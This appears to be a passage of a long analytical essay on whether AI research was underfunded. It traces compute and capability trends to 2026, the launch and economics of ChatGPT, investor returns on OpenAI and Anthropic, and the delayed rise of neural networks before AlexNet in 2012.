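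Training compute for leading language models kept growing, however. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs were rising about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. On these figures, higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in compute.

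Capabilities are harder to track, because models eventually get nearly everything right on any given test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each test and the capability of each AI model together, much as chess ratings can cover both puzzles and players. This puts results from easy old tests and hard new ones on a single scale. On that scale, capability rises in a straight line over time, even though the calculation uses no information about dates or compute.

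Epoch AI's own capability index works in a similar way. Its leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models not trained to reason this way improved by 6 points a year. Points on the index have no natural meaning, so a gain of 14 need not be more than twice as useful as a gain of 6. But the leading score rose faster than it had before, so the index shows no slowdown.

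These results refute the 2022 forecasts that both compute and progress would slow within a few years. They don't fully refute the catch-up claim, which implies a slowdown only after spending has caught up. Spending has kept growing, so the claim's supporters can say that the catch-up is still under way. But if it was still under way in 2026, after a roughly 10,000-fold increase, then either spending in 2020 was thousands of times too low or the right level has been rising too. Nothing known in 2020 justified a budget thousands of times larger, and if the right level has been rising, then new discoveries are part of the explanation.

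### New gaps after reasoning models

Reasoning models are evidence for the second possibility. In June 2024, three months before they appeared, Aschenbrenner described a large untapped potential in letting models reason for longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would be equivalent to several months. He suspected that relatively small changes in training would be enough to let models use this longer reasoning well. According to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, early reasoning models gained about as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as a tenfold increase in training compute would have given.

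Companies had spent little on this kind of training before, so they could increase their spending quickly. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) described this as using up a new compute overhang, and expected the overhang to run out fairly soon. A discovery had opened a gap, which companies then closed by spending more, as happened over a longer period with the transformer. Both episodes fit the idea of catching up, but companies could not have closed either gap before someone found the method.

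Pure scaling has probably become less important since then. Epoch AI's essay on software progress says that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data is the more likely reason. This is compatible with average fivefold growth in compute since 2020, but it fits poorly with the view that the gains came mostly from money spent on old methods. A defender of that view could answer that the new training mainly brings out abilities the models already had, and *Slowdown After 2028* reports some signs of this.

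The remaining forecasts of a slowdown concern the end of the decade. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep up the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. Redwood Research also expects compute growth to slow around 2029.

If growth does slow then, the cause may be that each expansion takes longer to build, rather than that companies have used up their opportunities. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that early developers could rent a small amount of computing, whereas later ones had to buy tens of thousands of chips. Investors prefer to increase spending about tenfold at a time and look at the results before continuing. As these steps take longer, growth slows even when every step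 pays off.

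## User and market data after ChatGPT

OpenAI earned very little from language models in the two and a half years after it announced GPT-3. Then ChatGPT, which its makers considered a modest update, gained a million users in five days. Companies may have failed to offer a product that people already wanted, or the models may have only just become good enough. There is evidence for both. A suitable model existed for most of 2022 before the public could easily use it, but the GPT-3 of 2020 was not good enough for such a product.

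### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model and get its output back. In Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did this because it needed much more money to train the next model and nobody there could think of a product to build with GPT-3, so they hoped outside developers would. Some start-up founders were excited, but few other people noticed.

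| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Developers, with a waiting list until November 2021 |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Developers |
| During 2022 | GPT-3.5 models | Developers, under other names |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Almost anyone with a web browser, free |

The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022). AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on text and computer code, and noted that OpenAI had not mentioned it before.

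In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), four of the people who made ChatGPT described how little of it was new. Jan Leike said it was not fundamentally more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman said the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ much. Liam Fedus said the team had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

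The main technical change was training on dialogue. People wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the data from InstructGPT. Fedus said the conversations had a big positive effect. OpenAI's announcement gives an example in which a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer was that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's included the fact that he died in 1506. OpenAI chose the example, so it may exaggerate the difference, but a first-time user would have noticed an improvement of this kind.

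The size of the response surprised OpenAI. Altman said he would have expected about a tenth as much attention. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that early testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI tried building specialised chatbots for professionals instead, but lacked the data to train them and released the general one almost as a last resort. Greg Brockman admitted he had doubted it would work. Fedus remembered the trial more favourably, saying that about a tenth of the testers had used the chatbot every day and that the trial had given the team confidence.

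These people knew the model better than anyone and had watched others use it, yet they underestimated demand. An investor in 2020 had much less information. However, the release that revealed the demand took only about two weeks to prepare, because most of the system already existed.

### Users and revenue

*Inside OpenAI* (Orosz, 2023) gives user numbers for ChatGPT's first year, and OpenAI published a later figure with a study of how people use ChatGPT. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, gives the latest figures of more than 1.2 billion weekly active users and more than 100 million paying users.

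| Date | Users |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million after five days |
| January 2023 | 100 million a month |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week |
| September 2025 | 700 million a week |
| December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion a week, more than 100 million of them paying |

*GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) reports that GPT-3 took up to two years to reach a million users. Comparing this with ChatGPT's growth exaggerates the difference in appeal, because GPT-3's users were mostly developers, who had to pay once their free credit ran out. Many other people used GPT-3 through products those developers had built.

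Revenue is a better measure of what the models were worth to customers. According to internal documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI expected to take in just under $30 million in 2022, $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. By August 2023 it was reportedly earning about $80 million a month (Taylor 2023, *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*). That is about 32 times the monthly average it had expected for 2022 and close to the average it had forecast for 2024.

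Much of this growth came from GPT-4, which OpenAI offered to ChatGPT's paying subscribers from March 2023. Revenue in August 2023 therefore reflects both a new capability and demand that existed before it, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two.

In the same documents, OpenAI projected that in 2022, before it had many customers, it would spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other costs. These add up to $544.5 million, which Kahn gives as the net loss. Subtracting revenue would leave a loss of about $515 million, so one of the figures may be mislabelled. Either way, OpenAI was spending about 18 times what it earned. Microsoft had invested $3 billion by then, including $2 billion that neither company had disclosed. At least one laboratory was therefore getting a lot of money for language models before the public showed any interest in them.

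### Google's alarm

Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" after ChatGPT came out. Google had more than 90% of the search market and had earned $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had about 3% of the market, and Microsoft was reportedly planning to add ChatGPT to Bing.

Google's managers had been holding back a similar chatbot since 2020, so what the technology could do can't have been their main cause for alarm. They learned from ChatGPT's release that huge numbers of people would use a chatbot that often made mistakes, and that a rival was willing to offer one, so Google could no longer protect its search revenue by waiting. Its reaction is therefore evidence that it misjudged demand and its competitors, but not that it failed to understand language models.

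According to UCLA Anderson Review, investors also saw Alphabet, Google's parent company, as a potential loser from generative AI at first, but its shares later rose along with those of other large technology companies.

### The share-price study

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT changed the value of companies whose employees do work that a language model could speed up. The researchers took 19,265 task descriptions from an American database of occupations and had GPT-3.5 judge whether a tool like ChatGPT, on its own or with extra software, could at least halve the time each task took without lowering its quality. Programmers were rated as highly exposed and health workers as less so (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). The researchers then used millions of online career profiles to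 estimate how exposed each listed company's workforce was, and sorted the companies into five groups by exposure.

Their main result compares the most exposed group with the least exposed. An investor who bought shares in the first and bet against the second would have gained more than 0.4% a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Using the figure of 0.44% from Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, a later version of the study, ten trading days give

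1.0044^10 − 1 ≈ 4.5%

which is close to the 5% in the revised abstract by Eisfeldt and colleagues. By the end of March 2023 the gain was over 9%.

The effect varied a lot between industries. Publishing and computing companies gained, while finance and transport companies lost value overall. Within finance, the more exposed companies did better than the less exposed ones. In property, the more exposed companies did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to replace them. Comparing companies only within their own industries still gave a difference of about 0.4% a day.

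A similar model had been on sale for months when these prices moved. If investors had already known what it could do and how quickly people would take it up, its release as a chatbot should have changed little. So they must have learned something, but it need not have been about the technology. Suppose exposed companies would be worth V per cent more if language models came into wide use, and investors put the chance of that at p. When p changes, the price change is roughly

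(p after − p before) × V

If V is 20%, a rise in p from 10% to 35% produces a gain of 5%. An investor who had tried the earlier models and settled on 10% may have judged them well, since nobody yet knew whether ordinary people would use them. A jump in price could mean that investors had made a mistake earlier, but we would also expect one when an uncertain product turns out to be popular.

Prices continued to move apart for several weeks even though anyone could test ChatGPT on the first day, which looks more like investors slowly working out what they had missed. But more news arrived during those months, including Microsoft's new investment in January and GPT-4 in March, so the 9% gain can't all be a delayed response to the original release.

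Interest rates may also have contributed. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled that it would soon slow its rate increases, and technology shares jumped. Companies with exposed workforces tended to have fewer physical assets and high share prices relative to their assets, and such shares often react strongly to interest rates. Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted for movements in the whole market, and the comparisons within industries also help, but data from a single two-week period can't rule out an effect from interest rates.

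Longer-term share prices are weaker evidence. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Nvidia's shares rose 150% and Meta's 142% after ChatGPT's release. Both had fallen steeply beforehand, so part of the rise was a recovery. Nvidia's gain also depended on many companies later deciding to buy more chips.

The share-price study covers companies that might use language models, so it provides little evidence about the profits available to a company that built one. If investors were right, some of the benefit would go to other companies' shareholders, which is the usual gap between social and private returns.

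### Returns on early stakes

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by early 2023. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft's share of about 27% was worth roughly $135 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). Microsoft also sells OpenAI computing power. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total. Amy Hood expected in 2019 that most of the gain would come from selling computing power, which now looks like a reasonable forecast.

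Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, which put a price on several other stakes. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held shares worth about $25 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. The table also includes a figure for the investment firm Sound Ventures from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, and one for three investors described by Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*.

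| Investor | Company | Investment | Gain on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13 billion, committed by early 2023 | About 10 times, by October 2025 |
| Sound Ventures | Anthropic | $435 million | About 16 times, by November 2026 |
| Notable Capital, GIC and Baillie Gifford | Anthropic | Billions in total, before the flotation | About 15 times, by November 2026 |

Company valuations rose more than investors' returns did. Notable Capital bought into Anthropic in March 2025, when the company was valued at $61.5 billion. The offer price valued it at 24 times that, but Notable's return was 15 times, because Anthropic had issued many new shares in between and each early share represented about 40% less of the company. Employees also kept a large part of the gain. At the offer price, their shares and options were worth nearly $250 billion, or about a sixth of the company.

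Most of this money was invested after ChatGPT, so the returns are weak evidence about decisions before 2020. Only $3 billion of Microsoft's $13 billion came before the deal of January 2023. When Notable invested, the importance of language models was widely known, and many people still thought the price was too high. A fifteenfold gain on an investment made more than two years after ChatGPT is more likely to reflect uncertainty about which companies would succeed than a failure to see something obvious. A bet with a 10% chance of returning 15 times the stake and a 90% chance of returning nothing returns 1.5 times the stake on average, which is a good but plausible return.

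The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Anthropic's largest backer before ChatGPT, invested about $500 million in 2022 and collapsed that November. Its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, a small fraction of what the shares would have fetched two years later. FTX's investment is further evidence that language-model companies could raise large sums before ChatGPT.

We hear about these stakes because the companies succeeded. Element AI, a Canadian company co-founded by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, raised about $257 million from 2016 onwards and was worth a reported $230 million when ServiceNow bought it in 2020. Vicarious, which set out in 2010 to build human-like AI, raised around $250 million, and an Alphabet company bought it for $100 million in 2022. Both had well-known researchers and wealthy supporters. If an investor put equal sums into ten such laboratories,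 and one returned ten times the money and the others half of it, the overall return would be

(10 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 1.45 times

before allowing for the years of waiting. Christiano wrote in 2021 that he would not be surprised by a tenfold return in a case picked because it had worked, and the returns in the table are not far above that.

OpenAI's returns are also not yet secure. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had not grown for two months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, although it reportedly still had $130 billion. Its operating loss in its latest quarter was $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic has lost in its whole history, according to Landymore (2026),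 *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Some of Microsoft's $10 billion of quarterly revenue therefore came from OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft itself. Anthropic is in a better position, and its shares were 45% above the offer price on 4 December.

### A missing product or weak models

Altman's account of GPT-3's customers best explains its low revenue. He could remember only a few companies that built real businesses on it, and all of them sold copywriting, the one task GPT-3 did well enough to be worth paying for. By GPT-3.5, he thought there were perhaps eight such tasks.

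A simple calculation shows why small improvements can open up new uses. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking the model's attempt takes 10. If the attempt is usable with probability p, and the person otherwise has to do the work again, the average time is

10 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

The model saves time if p is above about 17%. If checking takes 45 minutes, as it might for a legal document, p has to exceed 75%. An advertisement is quick to check, and a bad one does little harm. Raising p from 50% to 80% therefore adds little value in copywriting but makes the model useful for many other kinds of work.

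This favours the view that the models of 2020 were too weak. But Altman also noticed that people loved talking to GPT-3 on OpenAI's test page for developers, even though it was "terrible at chat". OpenAI saw this demand early but did not yet know how to train a model to satisfy it.

By 2022 it did know, and a suitable model was on sale for about ten months before ChatGPT. Altman has said he expected someone else to turn it into a chatbot, and that OpenAI kept encouraging developers to try. Their failure to do so looks like a missed opportunity, for which OpenAI was partly responsible because its rules had long prohibited many kinds of chatbot. In a 2025 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Altman said products were still far behind what the models could do.

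In 2020 and 2021, the shortfall was therefore mostly in research on teaching existing models to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which was cheap to do. A few dozen more people working on this might have brought ChatGPT forward by several months, perhaps by a year. In 2022, the shortfall was in products, and a larger research budget would have made no difference. Neither shortfall is a good argument for having spent far more on pretraining before 2020.

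Companies could also have measured demand much sooner. Altman said that each ChatGPT conversation cost "single-digit cents" in computing, so a public trial with a million conversations would have cost less than $100,000. Running GPT-3 in 2021 may have cost several times as much, and its answers would have been worse. Even so, either OpenAI or Google could easily have afforded such a trial, and would have learned more from it about the value of a larger model than from any scaling law.

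## A comparison with neural networks before 2012

Nobody ran a cheap and revealing test in image recognition for years, either. In October 2012, three researchers from the University of Toronto presented AlexNet, a neural network that made about 40% fewer mistakes than its nearest rival in a contest for labelling photographs. They trained it on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each, and much of its design dated from the 1980s. If such a large improvement was available for so little money, the neglect of language models might be part of a pattern.

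### The decline of neural networks

Neural networks fell out of favour twice. The earliest ones had a single layer of adjustable connections, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little such a network could learn. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's output to calculate how each parameter affects the error. This let researchers train networks with several layers. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built one that read handwritten digits. At one point it read more than 10% of cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

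The second decline had a technical cause, and researchers who switched to other methods were following the evidence they had. Hinton recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* that other methods worked better on modest-sized datasets in the 1990s. LeCun's approach also did badly on larger, more complex pictures. Caltech 101, a standard collection of photographs in the 2000s, had only 9,000 images in 101 categories, or about 90 per category. A network with millions of parameters can memorise so few examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

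AI as a whole was also short of money, unlike in the 2010s. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how grants became harder to get after the 1980s boom and how attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999.

### Canadian funding

Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with money from Canada's science funding agency and from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute supported by governments and private donors. In 2004 he and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural computation, which he led for ten years. Its early members included LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. Ilya Sutskever, who later led research at OpenAI, told Toronto Life that Hinton's laboratory had about ten students in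 the early 2000s.

The sums were small. Canada's industry department, ISED, gave CIFAR C$154 million for all its work between 1987 and 2021. CIFAR's core budget has been about C$21 million a year in recent years, and Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* counts 14 research programmes. If the budget were split equally, each programme would get C$1.5 million a year, or C$12 million from 2004 to 2012. The true figure was probably lower, because the budget figure comes from later years. C$12 million is slightly more than the estimated cost of the GPT-3 project. It leaves out university salaries and other grants, but it suggests that keeping the field's leading researchers in contact with one another took little money.

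### Early results on graphics chips

Researchers were running neural networks on graphics chips at least eight years before AlexNet. In 2004, Oh and Jung made a text-detecting network about 20 times faster by moving its matrix multiplications to a graphics card. In 2006, Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft used a graphics card to train convolutional networks about four times faster. These networks, which LeCun had developed for digits, slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so they need far fewer parameters than networks with separate connections for every pixel. In 2009, Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported training a different kind of network, with 100 million parameters (AlexNet had 60 million), in about a day instead of several weeks.

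Sevilla and colleagues date the start of the deep learning era to 2010 rather than 2012, partly because they think training large models on GPUs was already common by then. OpenAI says it was uncommon before 2012. Downloads of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its GPUs, peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, which fits OpenAI's description better.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, reported a new record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained ordinary neural networks with plain backpropagation on GPUs, which was more than 40 times faster than using standard processors. Cireșan and colleagues concluded that cheaper computing might matter more than better algorithms, nine years before Sutton argued something similar in "The Bitter Lesson".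 They also expected the approach to work on many other kinds of pattern.

In 2011 the group won a contest for recognising traffic signs, with an error rate of 0.56%. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that this was half the error rate of human volunteers and a sixth that of the best method without neural networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wrote it, ran the Lugano laboratory and had an interest in its reputation, but the contest had independent organisers.

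Deep networks changed speech recognition before they changed image recognition. Hinton's group trained a speech network with CUDA in 2009 and got surprisingly good results. Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) dates the breakthrough in speech to a Microsoft system of 2011. In 2012, four of the leading speech laboratories published a joint paper in favour of deep networks.

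### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet in the 2012 contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network had eight layers, one more than a digit-reading network that LeCun described in 1998, but it had a thousand times as many parameters. It trained on the contest's 1.2 million photographs about 90 times over, which took five to six days and used about 0.005 petaflop/s-days of computation, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

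There were 1,000 categories, and a program's answer counted as correct if the right label was among its five best guesses. The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, so it needed several times as much computing as a single run. One network had an error rate of about 18% and would still have won easily.

Computers could have done the arithmetic needed to train AlexNet years earlier, so the amount of arithmetic can't explain why this happened in 2012. At full speed, BlueGene/L, the fastest supercomputer of 2005, would have taken under half an hour. Two of Nvidia's best gaming cards from late 2006 would have taken about 24 days at a third of their maximum speed. But each of those cards had only 768 megabytes of memory, compared with 3 gigabytes on each of AlexNet's cards, so the network would have had to be smaller.

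ImageNet contests had also taken place in 2010 and 2011, and nobody had entered a deep neural network in either. Suppose a company with an image-search product had spent $100,000 on a researcher's time and some equipment. Google bought the three researchers' new company for $44 million within months of their win. If we take that price as the gain, the attempt was worth making at any chance of success above

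$0.1 million / $44 million ≈ 0.23%

This is only a rough guide, because Google was mainly paying for the people. But after the traffic-sign contest, it would have been hard to defend a chance that low. So companies working on image recognition in 2011 seem to have missed a good bet, even given the information they had then.

### Missing data and methods

The case that AI research was underfunded is much weaker before 2010, because researchers lacked a large set of labelled images. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, began building ImageNet, a set of 14 million images, in 2007 and published it in 2009. She and a student calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images. They finished in about two years by using Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website opened in 2005 where people are paid to do small tasks.

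ImageNet's labels probably cost far more than AlexNet's hardware. Li's team paid three people to check each image, for a total of 42 million judgements. At an assumed one cent each, these would have cost $420,000, or 420 times the price of the two graphics cards. Li wrote that her laboratory spent those years "on the knife-edge of our finances". A mentor had told her she was taking the idea too far, and many colleagues doubted that existing algorithms would benefit from so many images. This is the clearest case in this history where more money would have helped, because a richer sponsor who shared her view could have had such a dataset ready by about 2008.

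At first, the contests made ImageNet look like a mistake. The 2010 winner was only slightly better than earlier work, and the 2011 winner barely improved on that. Understanding AI quotes Li as wondering whether she had lost her bet.

Nvidia announced CUDA in late 2006 and released it in 2007. Before that, programmers who wanted to run other kinds of calculations on graphics chips had to express them as graphics operations.

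- In 2006, Hinton and colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time on unlabelled data before adjusting the whole. This revived interest in deep networks, but the Lugano group's record of 2010 showed that, with enough computing, people could do without it.
- Around 2010, researchers began using rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In one of the Toronto group's tests, a network with these units learned about six times faster than one with the older kind.
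- In July 2012, the Toronto group described dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely on a few of them. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that AlexNet needed dropout, along with altered copies of the training images, because so large a network would otherwise memorise its examples.

An exact copy of AlexNet was therefore impossible before mid-2012. A version without dropout might still have won in 2011, because AlexNet won by such a large margin. With the dataset that existed, the avoidable delay was at most about two years, or perhaps four if someone had also paid for the labels earlier.

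### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) explains the long wait differently. She argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors carry out instructions in sequence and repeatedly wait for data from memory, which made them slow at the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but with these processors researchers could not show what large networks could do.

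Her most vivid example is a Google experiment from 2012 that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Almost any university group could buy four GPUs, while only a few companies had 16,000 cores to spare, so suitable hardware reduced the number of people researchers had to convince.

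AI funders were not at fault for this overhang, even though it could look like underinvestment in hardware. Several groups built chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but each new design cost too much and had too few buyers. For most of that period, ordinary processors were also improving so quickly that they soon overtook specialised ones. Hooker estimates that a new chip today costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Gamers eventually paid for the chips that neural networks needed.

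But Hooker also reports that researchers were using GPUs for neural networks from the early 2000s, so unsuitable hardware explains the delay up to about 2007 much better than the delay in the last few years before AlexNet. *First Tragedy, then Parse* recommends preparing for hardware before it is common, and researchers did this in the GPU experiments of 2004–2009. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

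The transformer did not have to wait for suitable hardware, because it ran well on existing GPUs. Hardware can therefore explain little of the delay in scaling it, apart from the difficulty of connecting many chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers may now hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token at a time.

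### AlexNet and GPT-3 compared

| | AlexNet | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for one training run | About 0.005 petaflop/s-days | About 3,600 petaflop/s-days |
| Price of the hardware | About $1,000 | $34–220 million |
| Best earlier evidence | Low error rates on digits, traffic signs and speech | GPT-2 and the scaling laws |
| Comparable systems from others | Within about a year | After 7 months in secret, 12–14 months in public |
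| Delay that money could have avoided | 2–4 years | About 1 year |

AlexNet cost far less to train than GPT-3, so the delays before them may have had different causes. A student with a spare $1,000 could have trained AlexNet, so everyone who might have done it earlier either didn't think of it, doubted it would work or lacked the skill to program the chips. Training GPT-3 required approval from someone who controlled a large cluster, and that person could have believed in the idea but still refused because the cluster had other uses.

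The evidence for a larger training run was more precise in 2020 than before 2012. Kaplan and colleagues had a formula that covered eight orders of magnitude of compute, whereas Cireșan's group had a few excellent results on small pictures, mostly of written characters and traffic signs. Nobody knew whether those results would carry over to photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. But a lower error rate in image recognition was easier to put a price on than a lower loss in a language model.

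Others took about as long to copy AlexNet as to copy GPT-3. Most entrants in the 2013 ImageNet contest used deep networks, and one group that improved on AlexNet's design trained its network on a single graphics card in 12 days. Since copying GPT-3 cost thousands of times more, the similar delay means that companies were more determined in 2020 than in 2012. In speech recognition, Microsoft had a working system two years after Hinton's first results, while no company did the same for photographs. Companies moved fastest where they already had a use for a lower error rate, as Google did with its translation system in 2016.

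The idle gain was probably larger in 2012 than for GPT-3. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet reduced it by another 10.5 points, equal to more than four years of progress at that pace. Two contests are a very short trend, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. Cottier's rough estimate for GPT-3 was 11 months. Christiano's view predicts a larger gain in 2012, because few people were working on deep networks in 2011 and many more were working on language models by 2019.

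### Neglected ideas that did not succeed

We remember these two cases because they succeeded. Other approaches also had few supporters or lost the ones they had. Artificial life, the attempt to evolve lifelike behaviour in simulated creatures, attracted much interest in the early 1990s. A 1996 textbook cited in Communications of the ACM listed neural networks, rule-based AI, and a grouping of artificial life, robotics and genetic algorithms as the three main approaches. Artificial life later faded as a field. Thinking Machines, which built an unusual parallel computer in the 1980s, went bankrupt once its American military funding ended.

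CIFAR's record has the same problem. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* calls Hinton's programme the institute's most notable success. CIFAR funds its programmes for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once, so it supported many others on similar terms. Fourteen programmes, each at C$1.5 million a year, cost a total of C$168 million over eight years. If just one of them had brought modern neural networks forward by a year or two, the benefit to society would very probably have exceeded that total. This supports funding many small projects, but not picking one to receive a hundred times more money.

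The list of failures is unreliable too. In 2008, it would have included neural networks. Some ideas that look like failures now may succeed with better hardware or data, and if so, the share of neglected ideas that eventually succeed is higher than it seems.

The two cases are also not independent. Sutskever helped build AlexNet, and his 2017 argument for more hardware at OpenAI drew on the history of neural networks. The later success came partly from people who had learned from the earlier one, so it is weaker evidence of a general pattern than an unrelated example would be.

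Two cases are enough to refute the strongest version of the efficient-market argument, that nobody ever leaves a cheap and valuable experiment undone for years. They don't show how often this happens. To estimate that, someone would have to take a list of research topics made before the results were known and follow every topic on it. The 27 chapters in the 1995 first edition of the standard AI textbook, one of which covered neural networks, could serve as such a list.
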